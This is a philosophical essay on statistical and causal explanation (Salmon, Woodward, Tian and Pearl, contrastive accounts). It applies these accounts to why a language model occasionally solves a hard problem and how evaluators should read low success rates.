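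Another gap is that the target *Y* in a network that sorts photographs is the correct label, so the partition concerns which features of a photograph are relevant to its label. To explain a rare success, *Y* would have to be the model's success or failure, as it is for an assessor. An ideal assessor would give two inputs different predictions only if the model's chances of success on them differed, so it would compute a Salmon partition of the inputs. But its predictions would not show whether the features the assessor relied on influenced the model.

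### What the counts leave open

Salmon's rule gives the right result for the barometer, which has no influence on the weather. Unlike the barometer, the word "Notice" may influence the outcome. The model could have produced the same table in at least two ways.

In the first, the model draws "Notice" as its first token and continues from there. Texts that start with "Notice" often point out a useful fact about the problem, which leads to the substitution. The word causes success through the substitution. If a researcher made every run start with "Notice", about 46% of them would contain the substitution and about 28% would succeed.

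In the second case, the model reasons at length before it writes any visible text, and the researcher's records contain only the visible text. In some runs, the model finds the substitution during the hidden reasoning and then tends to present it with the word "Notice". Like the barometer, the word accompanies the outcome without causing it. Making every visible text start with "Notice" would change the style of the solutions, but the success rate might well stay at 4%.

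The counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the cases apart. Suppose a researcher knows that "Notice" was the first token drawn and that the prompt and the model never varied. The researcher can then rule out the second case, because no earlier difference between the runs could have produced both the word and the substitution. But Salmon's partition doesn't include this knowledge about how the model generates text.

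In the first case, the rule also removes a real cause from the explanation. Salmon noticed that the later steps of a causal process generally screen off the earlier ones. He remarks that in the paresis example, latent syphilis screens off the primary and secondary stages, yet nobody would conclude that the primary stage had nothing to do with the paresis. A defender of the rule can answer that "Notice" belongs in the explanation of something else, namely why the run contained the substitution. The word is relevant to that question (46% against 1%), and nothing in the table screens it off. This is reasonable, but the original question was how the model came to solve the problem, and an account that started with the opening word would answer it better than one that started halfway through.

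Salmon could not determine the direction of causation from frequencies alone. He considers a theatre company whose two leading actors fall ill after eating spoiled food, and the theatre cancels the performance. The food should explain the illness, and the cancellation should not. But the food does not screen off the cancellation, because even if we know the food was spoiled, learning that the theatre cancelled is further evidence that the actors were ill. Salmon says we must then allow experiments. The theatre could hire substitutes so that the play went ahead whether or not the actors were ill, or cancel it when everybody was healthy. Under those conditions, the cancellation would make no difference to the probability of illness, while changing the food still would.

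This repairs the example, but the repair depends on the experiment. Salmon wrote in the same essay that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. Other philosophers raised similar objections. King (1976) argued in *Statistical relevance and explanatory classification* that the factors we need for correct expectations are not enough for an explanation, which must also give at least a partial account of the nature of the thing. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the subject, Salmon accepts that statistical relevance has no explanatory force of its own and matters only as evidence of causes.

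### Low and high probabilities alike

Even if relevance is only evidence of causes, Salmon thought the resulting probability need not be high. He imagines an alloy of radioactive uranium-238 and stable lead-206 in which one atom decays during a certain minute. The half-life of uranium-238 is about 4.5 billion years, so even a uranium atom had only a tiny chance of decaying in that minute. Saying that the atom was uranium is still informative, because a lead atom would have had no chance of decaying.

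Hempel could reply that some undiscovered fact makes paresis probable. That reply doesn't work for the alloy, because the best available theory rules out such a fact. If an explanation must make its outcome probable, the alloy's improbable decays have no explanation. Salmon thought it a "peculiar prejudice" to suppose that only probable events can be explained.

Salmon can therefore answer the objection that citing the substitution only replaces one improbable event with another, because on his account improbable events can be explained too. If "Notice" and other factors are relevant to the substitution, the explanation lists them. If no factor is relevant, the explanation is that 5% of such runs contain the substitution and this was one of them. Explanations of separate runs can also be combined, because Salmon's account sets no minimum for their combined probability.

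Woodward, following Strevens, calls the view that low probabilities explain as well as high ones *egalitarian*, and the view that an explanation needs a high probability *elitist*. Richard Jeffrey was an early critic of the idea that statistical explanations are arguments, but he made an exception for what he called "beautiful cases", in which the probability is so high that there is no point in considering the alternative. One of his examples is a flat tyre. The random motion of air molecules could in theory reinflate it, but the chance is so small that we may as well treat the physics as an argument that the tyre will stay flat. Salmon reports Peter Railton's reply that the size of a probability can't make a difference in principle, so if an explanation of an improbable outcome is not an argument, neither is an explanation of a very probable one. Salmon agreed, though he admitted that he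 might be prejudiced.

In *Statistical Explanations*, a 1972 conference paper, Fetzer kept Hempel's idea that an explanation shows how much reason laws gave us to expect the event, but held that this reason may be weak. He also argued that statistical relevance is more fundamental than Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity and should replace it.

The history of science also provides evidence. As described earlier, Strevens argued that physicists accepted statistical theories partly because those theories made the observed facts highly probable. Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replies that biology provides better test cases than physics, and that biologists favoured theories because they gave outcomes the correct probabilities, high or low.

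Woodward illustrates an argument of this type with a coin. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and exactly 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of getting exactly 700 heads is only 2.75%, yet this result is excellent evidence for it. If a hypothesis must explain a result for that result to be evidence for it, then this hypothesis must explain a result that was improbable under it.

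The 100 runs with the substitution show the difference between a correct probability and a high one. Suppose one theory gives each run a 60% chance of success and a rival gives each a 90% chance. The rival makes each of the 60 successes more probable, but it makes the 40 failures much less probable, and the full set of results is about 33 trillion times more probable under the first theory. The higher probability that the rival gives the successes is therefore not a reason to prefer it.

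Strevens could accept this result, because the better theory still makes the whole body of evidence more probable than its rivals do. The example rules out judging a theory solely by the probability it gives to the successes. Whether the better theory also explains the individual successes depends on the assumed link between evidence and explanation, which Woodward rejects. The argument from evidence therefore supports Salmon less directly than the alloy example does.

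### Factors that lower the probability

Salmon's view led him to conclude that a fact can explain an event even when it lowers the event's probability, which many people find hard to accept. For example, two players pick one of two biased coins at random for each toss. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. A toss lands heads, and the players learn that they used the coin biased towards tails. This information lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. Salmon held that it still explains the result, because the correct explanation of an improbable event is that it was improbable and that such events happen with a certain frequency.

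Salmon then added a third, fair coin to the game. If a toss of the fair coin lands heads, identifying the coin leaves the probability of heads at 50%. He counted this as an explanation too, because it places the toss in the right cell of a relevant division.

In the 2,000-run example, 20 runs succeed without the substitution. For any one of these, Salmon's explanation is the same list as before, except that the last line is "This run does not contain the substitution", and the probability of success falls from 4% to about 1%. It would be absurd to say that the run succeeded *because* it lacked the substitution, and Salmon's model would be wrong if it implied this.

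The view doesn't quite imply this, because it doesn't single out one factor as the reason. An explanation of this kind lists the chances of success with and without the substitution, and which case the run belongs to. A reader learns that the AI model can solve the problem without the substitution, that it rarely does, and that it did so in this run. That information is useful, but it is much more about the model's general behaviour than about this run.

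Paul Humphreys proposed a form of explanation that fits the ordinary use of "because". Salmon illustrates it with a car that left the road at a bend *because* it was going too fast, *despite* the driver being alert. Speed is a contributing cause and alertness is a counteracting one. Humphreys requires at least one contributing cause, so counteracting causes alone do not explain an event. On this account, if the missing substitution is the only relevant fact we know about one of the 20 runs, we can say that the run succeeded despite lacking it, but we have not explained the success.

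Humphreys's explanations also need less revision when we learn something new. If we learn that there was sand on the road, we add it to the contributing causes and keep what we had, whereas Salmon's list would need new cells and new probabilities throughout. But if we then learn that the road was icy, we have to move the sand from "because" to "despite", since it would have helped the tyres to grip. Similarly, checking an answer might raise a model's success rate in general but lower it in runs where the model has already made a particular mistake, if the check tends to confirm the mistake.

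Sorting causes into contributing and counteracting ones seems a better way to handle factors that lower the probability. It keeps Salmon's point that a success can be explained even if it stays improbable, since a contributing cause may raise the chance from 4% to only 28%. But it requires knowing which factors are causes, and we can't tell that from the frequencies alone.

### The same facts behind success and failure

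Of the 100 runs with the substitution, 60 succeed and 40 fail. Salmon's explanation is the same for each success and each failure. It consists of the two success rates and the statement that the run contains the substitution.

This violates a principle that many philosophers regarded as basic. Salmon calls it Principle I and states it roughly as follows: if circumstances of a certain kind explain why an event happened on one occasion, circumstances of the same kind can't explain why it didn't happen on another. Hempel's model satisfies the principle because two incompatible outcomes can't both have a high probability in the same circumstances. The same concern motivates Mellor's test, which rules out any explanation that would explain the opposite outcome equally well.

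Salmon rejects Principle I because he argues that when a chance process produces some outcomes often and others rarely, we understand the rare ones just as well, or just as poorly, as the common ones. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time works the same way whichever side comes up, and there is no fact about it that we grasp only when it lands heads. So if the bias explains the heads, it also explains the tails. One must then either give up Principle I or say that nothing explains a single outcome of a chance process. Wolfgang Stegmüller and Georg Henrik von Wright rejected probabilistic explanations of single events for closely related reasons. Salmon, Railton and Peter Achinstein instead gave up Principle I.

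The main worry about giving up Principle I is that doing so seems to allow empty explanations. Suppose a family explains a relative's recovery from a serious illness as God's will, and would have explained the relative's death in the same way. Salmon agreed that this explains nothing scientifically, but for a different reason, which was that nobody can independently find out what God wills, so no evidence could count for or against the claim. Scientific explanations must use laws and facts that evidence can support, and this requirement excludes the family's explanation even without Principle I.

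By this standard, the explanation of the successful run is not empty, because its claim that runs with the substitution succeed 60% of the time could easily turn out to be false. If only 300 of another 1,000 such runs succeeded, researchers would have to abandon that claim. Saying "The model was lucky this time" after every success, without estimating the rate, would be much closer to the family's explanation.

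Salmon's reply shows that an explanation can have real content even if it fits both outcomes, but not that this content answers the question. Someone who compares two runs with the substitution and asks why one succeeded and the other failed will learn nothing from the 60% rate, because it applies equally to both. The 1,000 further runs would also test a claim about the rate, and wouldn't show why those two runs differed. Woodward therefore keeps Principle I and takes the other option, that the probabilities have explanations but the single outcomes do not.

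## The view that probabilities do not explain single successes

Woodward argues against explanations such as "All radium atoms have a certain probability of decaying within a given time, this is a radium atom, and so it decayed." The equivalent for a language model would be "Runs on this problem have a 4% chance of success, this was such a run, and so it succeeded." Hempel and Salmon disagreed about how high the probability had to be, but both accepted some explanations of this form. Woodward rejects them all, even when the probability is close to 1.

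He does think that quantum mechanics explains a great deal about radium, including why its atoms have the probability of decay they do. In the same way, a coin's shape, its weight and how it is tossed can explain why it has a 60% chance of landing heads, but that chance doesn't explain why it landed heads on a particular toss.

### What a probability depends on

Woodward's main example is a particle that meets an energy barrier. In classical physics, a particle with less energy than the barrier's height always turns back, like a ball rolling too slowly to get over a hill. In quantum mechanics, it has some probability of getting through. Physicists derive this probability from the Schrödinger equation, a basic law of quantum mechanics, together with the particle's mass and energy and the barrier's height and width. The same derivation gives the probability for other values of these quantities,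 so it shows that a higher or wider barrier would have been harder to get through.

For Woodward, this is what makes the derivation an explanation. He requires an explanation to identify conditions that would have changed the outcome if they had been different in some specified way. He calls this the w-condition, after the question "What if things had been different?", and he calls a factor that satisfies it a difference-maker. The change must be an intervention, meaning that someone changes the factor from outside without also affecting the outcome by another route. A barometer reading is not a difference-maker for a storm, because moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm.

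The probability of an outcome also fails the test. Suppose a radium atom had a 10% chance of decaying in a certain period, and it decayed. If the chance had been 5%, the atom might still have decayed, and if it had been 90%, the atom might not have. Woodward says the same of probabilities of 0 and 1, because in the standard mathematics of continuous quantities an outcome with probability 0 can still happen. He also doubts that anyone can intervene on a probability directly. We can change a coin's chance of landing heads by changing its weight, but we can't change the chance and leave everything else about the coin alone.

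The w-condition works well for questions about success rates. In the 2,000-run example, 5% of the runs contain the substitution. If a new prompt raised this share to 20% and left the success rates with and without the substitution unchanged, the overall success rate would rise from 4% to about 13%. Hempel's derivation of the 4% uses the same figures. Woodward would add that the figures must show what would happen if someone changed the prompt this way, and the counts alone don't establish that.

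Woodward also rejects Hempel's explanation of why a series of 100 runs contains at least one success. The probability of that result, 98%, is still below 1, and he sees no difference in principle between explaining a series this way and explaining a single run. But the w-condition allows a different explanation. Suppose the first success came in run 37. If the researcher had stopped after 36 runs, there would have been no success, so the series contains one because the researcher kept going. This explanation doesn't depend on the 4% or the 98%, and it would be equally good if success had been far less likely.

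### How a cause explains a single outcome

Woodward accepts that untreated syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis. This is consistent with the view that probabilities do not explain single events, because on his account the 25% probability of paresis given untreated syphilis isn't part of the explanation. Untreated syphilis is a difference-maker because only people who have it develop paresis, so Jones would not have developed paresis without it. A doctor could give the same explanation without knowing how often syphilis leads to paresis.

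Now suppose Smith also has untreated syphilis, which gave him a 75% chance of avoiding paresis, and he avoids it. If an explanation only had to make its outcome probable, Smith's syphilis would explain why he didn't develop paresis. On Salmon's view, the same facts about syphilis explain both men's outcomes. Woodward finds both results absurd. Smith would have avoided paresis without syphilis too, so his syphilis made no difference.

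The example also shows why Woodward keeps the principle, which Salmon rejected, that the same circumstances can't explain an outcome on one occasion and its absence on another. He can't see what it would mean for an outcome to depend on a factor if the factor were related in the same way to the outcome's absence.

A referee for Woodward's paper suggested a counterexample. Only people who have had disease X can catch disease Y. X sometimes causes Y directly, but in other patients it produces immunity to Y. So X seems able to explain both why one patient has Y and why another doesn't. Woodward replies that X affects Y by two routes, and that we should examine each with the other held fixed. Among patients without immunity, X can only promote Y. The immunity, a separate factor, explains why other patients don't get Y.

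In the earlier example, a model never solves a problem unless it first proves a lemma. On Woodward's account, the lemma explains each success, even though only a quarter of the runs that prove it succeed, but it doesn't explain the failures among those runs. The 2,000 runs are harder to judge. Because 20 of them succeeded without the substitution, we can't assume that a successful run with the substitution would have failed without it.

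### The probability that the substitution was necessary

Statisticians have a measure for cases like this. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate whether a patient's disease is due to an exposure, and courts use it to decide whether a product caused an injury. For the successful run,

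```
PN = P(the run would have failed without the substitution |
       it contained the substitution and succeeded)
```

Counts of successes and failures don't give this number directly, because nobody sees the same run both with and without the substitution. But they put bounds on it if nothing earlier in a run affects both whether the model writes the substitution and whether it would succeed in some other way. Tian and Pearl call a factor exogenous when the cases that have it would have succeeded without it at the same rate as the cases that actually lack it.

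Under this assumption, we can work out the limits by counting:

1. Of the 100 runs with the substitution, 60 succeeded.
2. Without it, they would have succeeded at the rate of the other 1,900 runs, which is 20/1,900, or 1.05%. About one of the 100 would therefore have succeeded anyway.
3. If that run is among the 60 successes, about 59 of the 60 needed the substitution.
4. If it is among the 40 failures, all 60 needed it.

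As a formula, this is

```
(0.60 − 0.0105) / 0.60  ≤  PN  ≤  1
```

and the lower limit is about 98%. It equals 1 − 1/57, where 57 is the ratio of the two success rates. Sampling error makes little difference here. If the true rates were two typical errors less favourable, at about 50% and 1.5%, the lower limit would still be 97%.

Step 4 describes a run in which the substitution did harm, because the model would have found the answer without it. To exclude such cases, Tian and Pearl also assume monotonicity, which here means that the substitution never turns a success into a failure. The one run that would have succeeded anyway must then be among the 60 successes, so the probability of necessity is exactly 98%, the lower limit. Monotonicity gives a definite value but doesn't strengthen the case for the substitution.

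If monotonicity is not assumed, at most about one of the 40 failed runs (2.6%) would have succeeded without the substitution. The figures therefore support the asymmetry that Woodward saw in the paresis example, in that the substitution was necessary for nearly all of the successes and responsible for almost none of the failures.

A high probability of necessity doesn't require a high success rate. Without the substitution, the model succeeded in half of the 30 runs in which it tried small numbers first and in about 0.3% of the other runs. If trying small numbers first is exogenous among runs without the substitution, the probability that it was necessary for one of these successes is at least 99%. By Woodward's standard, trying small numbers first is a slightly better candidate for an explanation than the substitution, although success is less likely with it than with the substitution.

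### When something earlier affects both

All of this assumes exogeneity, which may not hold. A run that sets up the problem clearly may be more likely both to include the substitution and to succeed by another method. In that case, the 100 runs with the substitution would have done better than the other 1,900 even without it.

A researcher could check this by stopping the model from writing the substitution in any run and measuring the success rate again. If the substitution is exogenous, the overall rate should fall from 4% to about 1%. Suppose it falls only to 2.5%, or 50 successes in 2,000 runs. The 1,900 runs that already lacked the substitution still account for 20 of these, so the other 30 must come from the 100 runs that would have contained it. Then as few as 30 of the 60 original successes with the substitution may have needed it, and the lower limit on the probability of necessity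 drops from 98% to 50%.

Errors of this kind can also make a factor look less important than it was. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. These figures suggest that the drug was necessary for only about an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. But when patients could choose, only 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who didn't. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have survived without it, because the patients who were going to die anyway had all avoided it.

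The opening word "Notice" from the previous section doesn't threaten exogeneity if it affects success only by leading to the substitution. The word may also be a difference-maker itself. If the model draws it as the first token, with no hidden reasoning before it, the word must be exogenous. The success rate is 28% with the word and 1.7% without it, so the probability that the word was necessary for a success is at least 94%. Salmon's rule removed "Notice" from the explanation, but Woodward's condition keeps both the word and the substitution, since changing either one would probably have changed the result.

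### Whether 98% is enough

One of Woodward's own examples suggests that a high probability that a cause was necessary isn't enough to conclude that it explains the outcome. He imagines that another cause gives Jones a 10% chance of paresis even without syphilis, and that untreated syphilis raises the chance to 35%. If syphilis is exogenous, the probability that it was necessary is at least 71%. Woodward says that we still can't conclude that syphilis explains the paresis, because the other cause might have produced it. He gives no figure at which we could conclude this, and his reason applies just as well at 98%. Twenty runs succeeded without the substitution, so we can't rule out that this one would have too.

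Woodward says that the claim "Jones would not have developed paresis without syphilis" is false in this case because, given what we know, paresis might have occurred anyway. But if there is a fact about what would have happened to Jones, our ignorance of it doesn't make the claim false. It is better to say, as Woodward himself goes on to do, that syphilis may or may not be the explanation. Then the 98% measures how confident we should be that the run succeeded because of the substitution. The substitution alone is the explanation, and the probability is part of the evidence for that explanation.

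Courts already use probabilities in this way. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury. If the exposure is exogenous, an increase that large implies that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the injury. A risk ratio of 57 is far above that standard, although the standard for settling a lawsuit may not be the right one for accepting a scientific explanation.

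There may not always be a fact about what would have happened. Tian and Pearl's method treats probability as uncertainty about fixed background conditions, such as a patient's genes, and they say this does not work for the random events of quantum mechanics. A language model's seed seems to be a fixed background condition, since it determines every random draw. But one way to build a sampler is to list the tokens, give each a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and pick the token whose share contains a random number. Reordering the tokens would leave all the success rates the same, but the same random number could pick a different token. Whether this particular run would have failed without the substitution may therefore depend on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with how the model solved the problem. The limits of 98% and 100% hold for any order, because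 they depend only on the success rates.

If we instead treat the draws as pure chance, we can say only that the run would have had a 1% chance of success without the substitution. On the strictest reading of Woodward's condition, that is not enough for an explanation. But this reading would also rule out explanations that nobody doubts. For example, an ice cube melted because someone put it in warm water, even though, according to statistical mechanics, there is a minute chance that it would have melted in freezing water. Woodward needs to tolerate such small chances if his account is to cover ordinary causes. It is then hard to see why 1% must be too large, and the substitution seems a good explanation of the success if it is exogenous.

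Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the probability that a case lacking both the factor and the outcome would have had the outcome if the factor had been present. Assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, this is about 60% for the substitution. They think an adequate explanation should take account of both necessity and sufficiency. Woodward's treatment of paresis uses only necessity, so his view does little to distinguish a step that makes success 60% likely from one that makes it 5% likely, if in each case success is impossible without the step.

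### Why success rather than failure

Someone may accept that the substitution explains why the run succeeded and still ask why it succeeded *rather than failed*, given that 40 other runs with the substitution did fail. Philosophers call this a contrastive question. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causes, and that to answer a contrastive question is to give the information that would not have applied if the alternative had happened. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places where he has good friends, but that doesn't answer the question, because it would also have been a cause of a visit to Oxford.

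There may be no information that explains why a chance event had one outcome rather than another. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* describes Salmon's view of a random draw from an urn that holds one green ball for every four red ones. Salmon thought that the contents of the urn explain why someone drew a green ball, but not why the ball was green rather than red. Percival's *The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999) finds a similar distinction in Lewis. If events happen by chance, it seems we must either give up many everyday explanations or change our idea of chance. Lewis tried to avoid both by separating plain questions ("Why did this happen?") from contrastive ones ("Why did this happen rather than that?").

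Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain chance outcomes at all, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. On his account, as Sober presents it, a factor is relevant to the question "Why *E* rather than *A*?" if it changes the probability of *E*, assuming that either *E* or *A* happened. Every run either succeeds or fails, so here this is the same as Salmon's statistical relevance. The substitution is relevant because it raises the probability of success from 4% to 60%.

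Sober objects that a factor that changes the probability of *E* in this way must also change the probability of *A*, so Hitchcock's test doesn't pick out anything that favours what actually happened. He proposes that a cause explains why *E* happened rather than *A* only if it makes *E* more probable than *A*. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Choosing the fair coin raised the chance of heads, but it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails, because heads was still no more likely than tails.

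By Sober's standard, the substitution can explain why a run succeeded rather than failed, because success was 60% likely and failure 40%. A lemma that leads to success only a quarter of the time can't explain this, because failure is still more likely. With two possible outcomes, his condition is equivalent to Mellor's threshold of one half, but with more than two it is more permissive. For example, if after the lemma the model has a 25% chance of giving the correct answer, 12, and a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer 15, the lemma may explain why it answered 12 rather than 15.

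Sober also concludes that syphilis doesn't explain why Jones developed paresis rather than avoiding it. He seems to contradict Woodward because they make different comparisons. Woodward compares Jones with how he would have been without syphilis, while Sober compares the two possible outcomes for Jones once he had it. Woodward's comparison supports the substitution as an explanation of a run's success at any success rate, provided that success without it was very unlikely. Sober's comparison is between the 60 successes and the 40 failures, and the substitution can't explain that difference because all 100 runs contain it. Sober's condition seems too permissive here. A 60% chance may show that success was more likely than failure, but explaining what separates the two groups requires a later difference between them.

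*Making a Difference*, by Lipton, describes how to look for such a difference. To explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we need a cause of Smith's paresis that has no counterpart in Jones's history. Syphilis is the explanation if only Smith had it, but if both men had it, we need another cause. Likewise, the substitution can explain why run 37 succeeded when run 38, which lacked it, failed. It can't explain why run 37 succeeded when run 52, which also contained it, failed. Lipton admits that real cases usually differ in more than one relevant way and that his account doesn't yet say how to handle this. This is a serious limitation for language models, because two long runs may differ in almost every sentence.

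Lipton thinks we compare Smith with Jones mainly because we can't make the comparison we really want, between Smith as he is and Smith as he would have been without paresis. Researchers who study language models come much closer to that comparison, because they can change one step of a run and resample from there, keeping everything before it identical.

### Replies from defenders of statistical explanation

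One could defend statistical explanation by relaxing the w-condition, so that a factor explains an outcome if the outcome *might* not have happened without it. Woodward objects that this would count irrelevant factors as explanations. For example, an atom decays in Los Angeles on a day when it is sunny in Shanghai. The atom might not have decayed if it had not been sunny there, because its decay was a matter of chance whatever the weather. But the weather in Shanghai doesn't explain the decay.

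Another proposal is that a factor explains an outcome if the outcome's *chance* would have been different without it. The substitution could then explain the success without any claim about what would have happened in the particular run. Woodward replies that the factor then explains the chance and not the outcome. He gives the example of a fair coin that lies heads up on a table and that nobody has tossed. A toss would have changed the chance of its being heads up, but he denies that the lack of a toss explains why it is heads up. The example is not very convincing, because if the coin was heads up to begin with, leaving it alone does seem to explain why it still is. His first reply is stronger, though it mostly restates the disagreement with Salmon.

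A defender could also be a pluralist and say there are several kinds of explanation, some of which don't cite difference-makers. Woodward thinks this is ad hoc. Explanations that only give us reason to expect an outcome, or that fit it into a pattern, already face many counterexamples, such as the man who takes birth control pills. Woodward also argues that if science aims at explanations, the standards for them must give consistent verdicts. If we could choose a new kind of explanation whenever two accounts disagreed, it would be unclear what they disagreed about.

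This is a good objection to a pluralism without rules, but a pluralist can match each kind of explanation to its own question. "How surprised should we be that the run succeeded?" and "What did the success depend on?" are both reasonable questions, and the 4% rate helps with the first. Woodward could accept this but deny that answering the first question explains the success. He makes a similar point about an ice cube in warm water. If someone is puzzled that it melts, saying that nearly all such ice cubes melt only makes the puzzle more general. It helps to show how the melting depends on the motion of the molecules, and he thinks this explains why melting is so probable.

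The remaining defence is that we need statistical explanations to choose between scientific theories. Many philosophers accept *inference to the best explanation*, the rule that we have reason to believe a hypothesis if it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Our evidence for statistical theories consists of single outcomes and frequencies, so if a theory has to explain its evidence, statistical theories must explain outcomes. Strevens's and Clatterbuck's arguments from the history of science both rely on a link of this kind between explanation and evidence.

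Woodward replies that we can often draw a conclusion from evidence without explaining either one. Physicists can work out the strength of gravity from two masses, the distance between them and the force they exert on each other, but these measurements don't explain why gravity has that strength. Statisticians likewise test whether a coin is fair without asking what would best explain each toss.

He then argues that statistical explanation is an "idle wheel" when we choose between theories. If low probabilities explain as well as high ones, every theory that gives an outcome some probability would, if true, explain it equally well. We then have to choose by checking which probabilities are accurate, and adding that the chosen theory explains the single outcomes doesn't affect the choice.

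Judging explanations by how probable they make a success can lead us to the wrong theory. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. By that standard, a 90% chance of heads would explain each head better than a 50% chance, but the full result is about 18 times more probable if the coin is fair. The standard also has odd results when a theory is known to be accurate. If quantum mechanics correctly gives one particle a 50% chance of getting through a barrier and another an 80% chance, we would have to say that it explains less about the first, even though it specifies exactly what both probabilities depend on.

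A defender of high probabilities can reply that the theory should explain the overall frequency rather than each outcome. For example, a fair coin will very probably land heads between 2 and 18 times in 20 tosses. Woodward objects that every hypothesis makes some range of results highly probable, so the defender needs a rule for choosing the range. A rule that worked would lead to the same conclusions as ordinary statistical tests, which don't need any claim about explanation.

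The idle-wheel argument is persuasive about how scientists choose theories. It is a weaker reason to deny that probabilities explain single outcomes, because people also want explanations for other purposes, such as repairing a machine or deciding who is to blame. For those purposes, Woodward has to rely on the w-condition, and his case is strong. A developer who wants a model to solve more problems of the same kind can't use the fact that a success had a 4% chance, but can try to make the substitution more common.

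## Whether the low rate belongs to the input or to its class

The 4% in the earlier example was an input rate, from 2,000 runs on a single problem. Published scores are usually class rates. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that most papers on agents run the model once on each task and report the share it solves. If a model scores 4%, a task it solved may be one it solves in 4% of runs, or one it solves every time while failing nearly all the others.

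Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Hempel's malaria example is a case of it. The same run may count as a run on an algebra problem, a long problem or this exact text, and its probability of success seems to depend on which class we choose.

### Two classes with the same rate

Imagine two classes of 100 inputs. In the *split* class, the model always solves the same four inputs and never solves the other 96. In the *even* class, it solves each input in 4% of runs. An evaluator who runs every input once should expect about four successes from either class.

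Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, we should use the narrowest class with a known rate, which here contains only the runs on this particular input. In the split class, that rate is 100%, so the success was certain, and the fact that the model always solves this input explains it. In the even class, the rate is still 4%, and the success has no explanation unless something later in the run made it probable.

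Salmon would ask whether the choice of input is statistically relevant, meaning whether it changes the probability of success. In the split class, it divides the runs into a group that all succeed and a group that all fail, and no other factor could divide them further by outcome. In the even class, it doesn't change the probability, so an explanation must leave it out. Any relevant factors must then be things that happen during the runs, as the substitution did. If there are none, Salmon's explanation is that 4% of such runs succeed and this was one of them.

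Woodward asks what would have changed the outcome. In the split class, a different seed would have made no difference, but replacing the input with one of the 96 would have turned the success into a failure. The explanation is whatever distinguishes the four inputs from the rest, and listing the four would not be enough. In the even class, no such replacement would change the success rate, so he would look for something within the run that made the difference.

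On all three views, then, something about the input explains a success in the split class, and something other than the input explains it in the even class. An evaluator who has only the 4% score can't tell which kind of explanation to look for.

### What one success shows about its input

If the evaluator knows that the model always solves some inputs in the class and never solves the rest, one success identifies an input that the model will always solve. If every input in the class has the same 4% success rate, the evaluator learns nothing new from a success, and the next run on the same input still has a 4% chance of succeeding.

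Most real classes fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often describe a spread of rates with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(0.04, 0.96) has an average of 4%. About 83% of its inputs have rates below 1%, and about 3% have rates above one half. If the model attempts a random input from this class, a success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 1 to *b*:

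```
before the run:      Beta(0.04, 0.96)    expected rate = 0.04 / 1.00 =  4%
after one success:   Beta(1.04, 0.96)    expected rate = 1.04 / 2.00 = 52%
```

The expected rate rises so much because inputs with high rates produce most of the successes. A single run is 90 times as likely to succeed on an input with a 90% rate as on one with a 1% rate. High-rate inputs are therefore common among the inputs the model has just solved, even though they are rare in the class. The input's own rate stays the same after the success, and only our estimate of it changes.

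The size of the change depends on how much the inputs differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variation in a model's results into two parts:

```
total variance = variance between questions
               + average variance between answers to the same question
```

If *m* is the class's success rate and *s* is the share of the total variance that lies between inputs, then after one success on an input, the expected success rate on that input is *m* + *s*(1 − *m*). Since *s* is 1 in the split class, 0 in the even class and one half in the beta example, the expected rates are 100%, 4% and 52%. Salmon's measure of unevenness, as a fraction of its maximum, would also equal *s* if each input were a separate cell.

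The 52% is just above Mellor's threshold of one half, but it can't explain the success, because the success is our only evidence for that figure. In Scriven's example of a collapsed bridge, the collapse was likewise the only evidence of severe metal fatigue. We need evidence about the input that doesn't come from the run we want to explain.

### Rerunning and rewording the input

Fresh runs on the same input provide that evidence. Wang points out that people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment, so nobody can repeat such cases independently. A language model can start again from the same prompt with no trace of the previous attempt.

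A few reruns are often enough. A single failure rules out the split class. Two successes in two reruns make the even class very unlikely, since it would produce them only 0.16% of the time. In the beta example, the expected rate after ten reruns is 92% if all succeed and 9% if all fail.

The researcher should leave the original success out of the count, because it is the reason for studying this input. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) similarly separates the attempts used to choose cases from those used to check them. It took 148 cases that looked ambiguous after four attempts and ran four more attempts on each. Over all eight attempts, the model succeeded at most twice in 55 cases, three to five times in another 55, and at least six times in 38. On the last four attempts alone, which played no part in choosing the cases, the model still had both successes and failures in 58% of cases.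 Intermediate success rates therefore seem to be real, although eight attempts are too few to measure any one of them well.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends running each task five times, and calls a pass that holds one time in five "luck recorded as competence". This is a fair warning about scores based on one run. But a 20% success rate on a problem that needs a long proof is far higher than guessing could achieve, so the model must have some relevant ability. A low input rate makes a success unreliable, but the success may still have an explanation.

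Reruns repeat the exact text of the input, so the researcher needs paraphrases to test whether a high success rate depends on the wording. If the model solves the original in every run but its paraphrases in only 4% of runs, something in the wording made the difference. If it solves the paraphrases just as often, the high rate applies to the problem, not just to the original wording.

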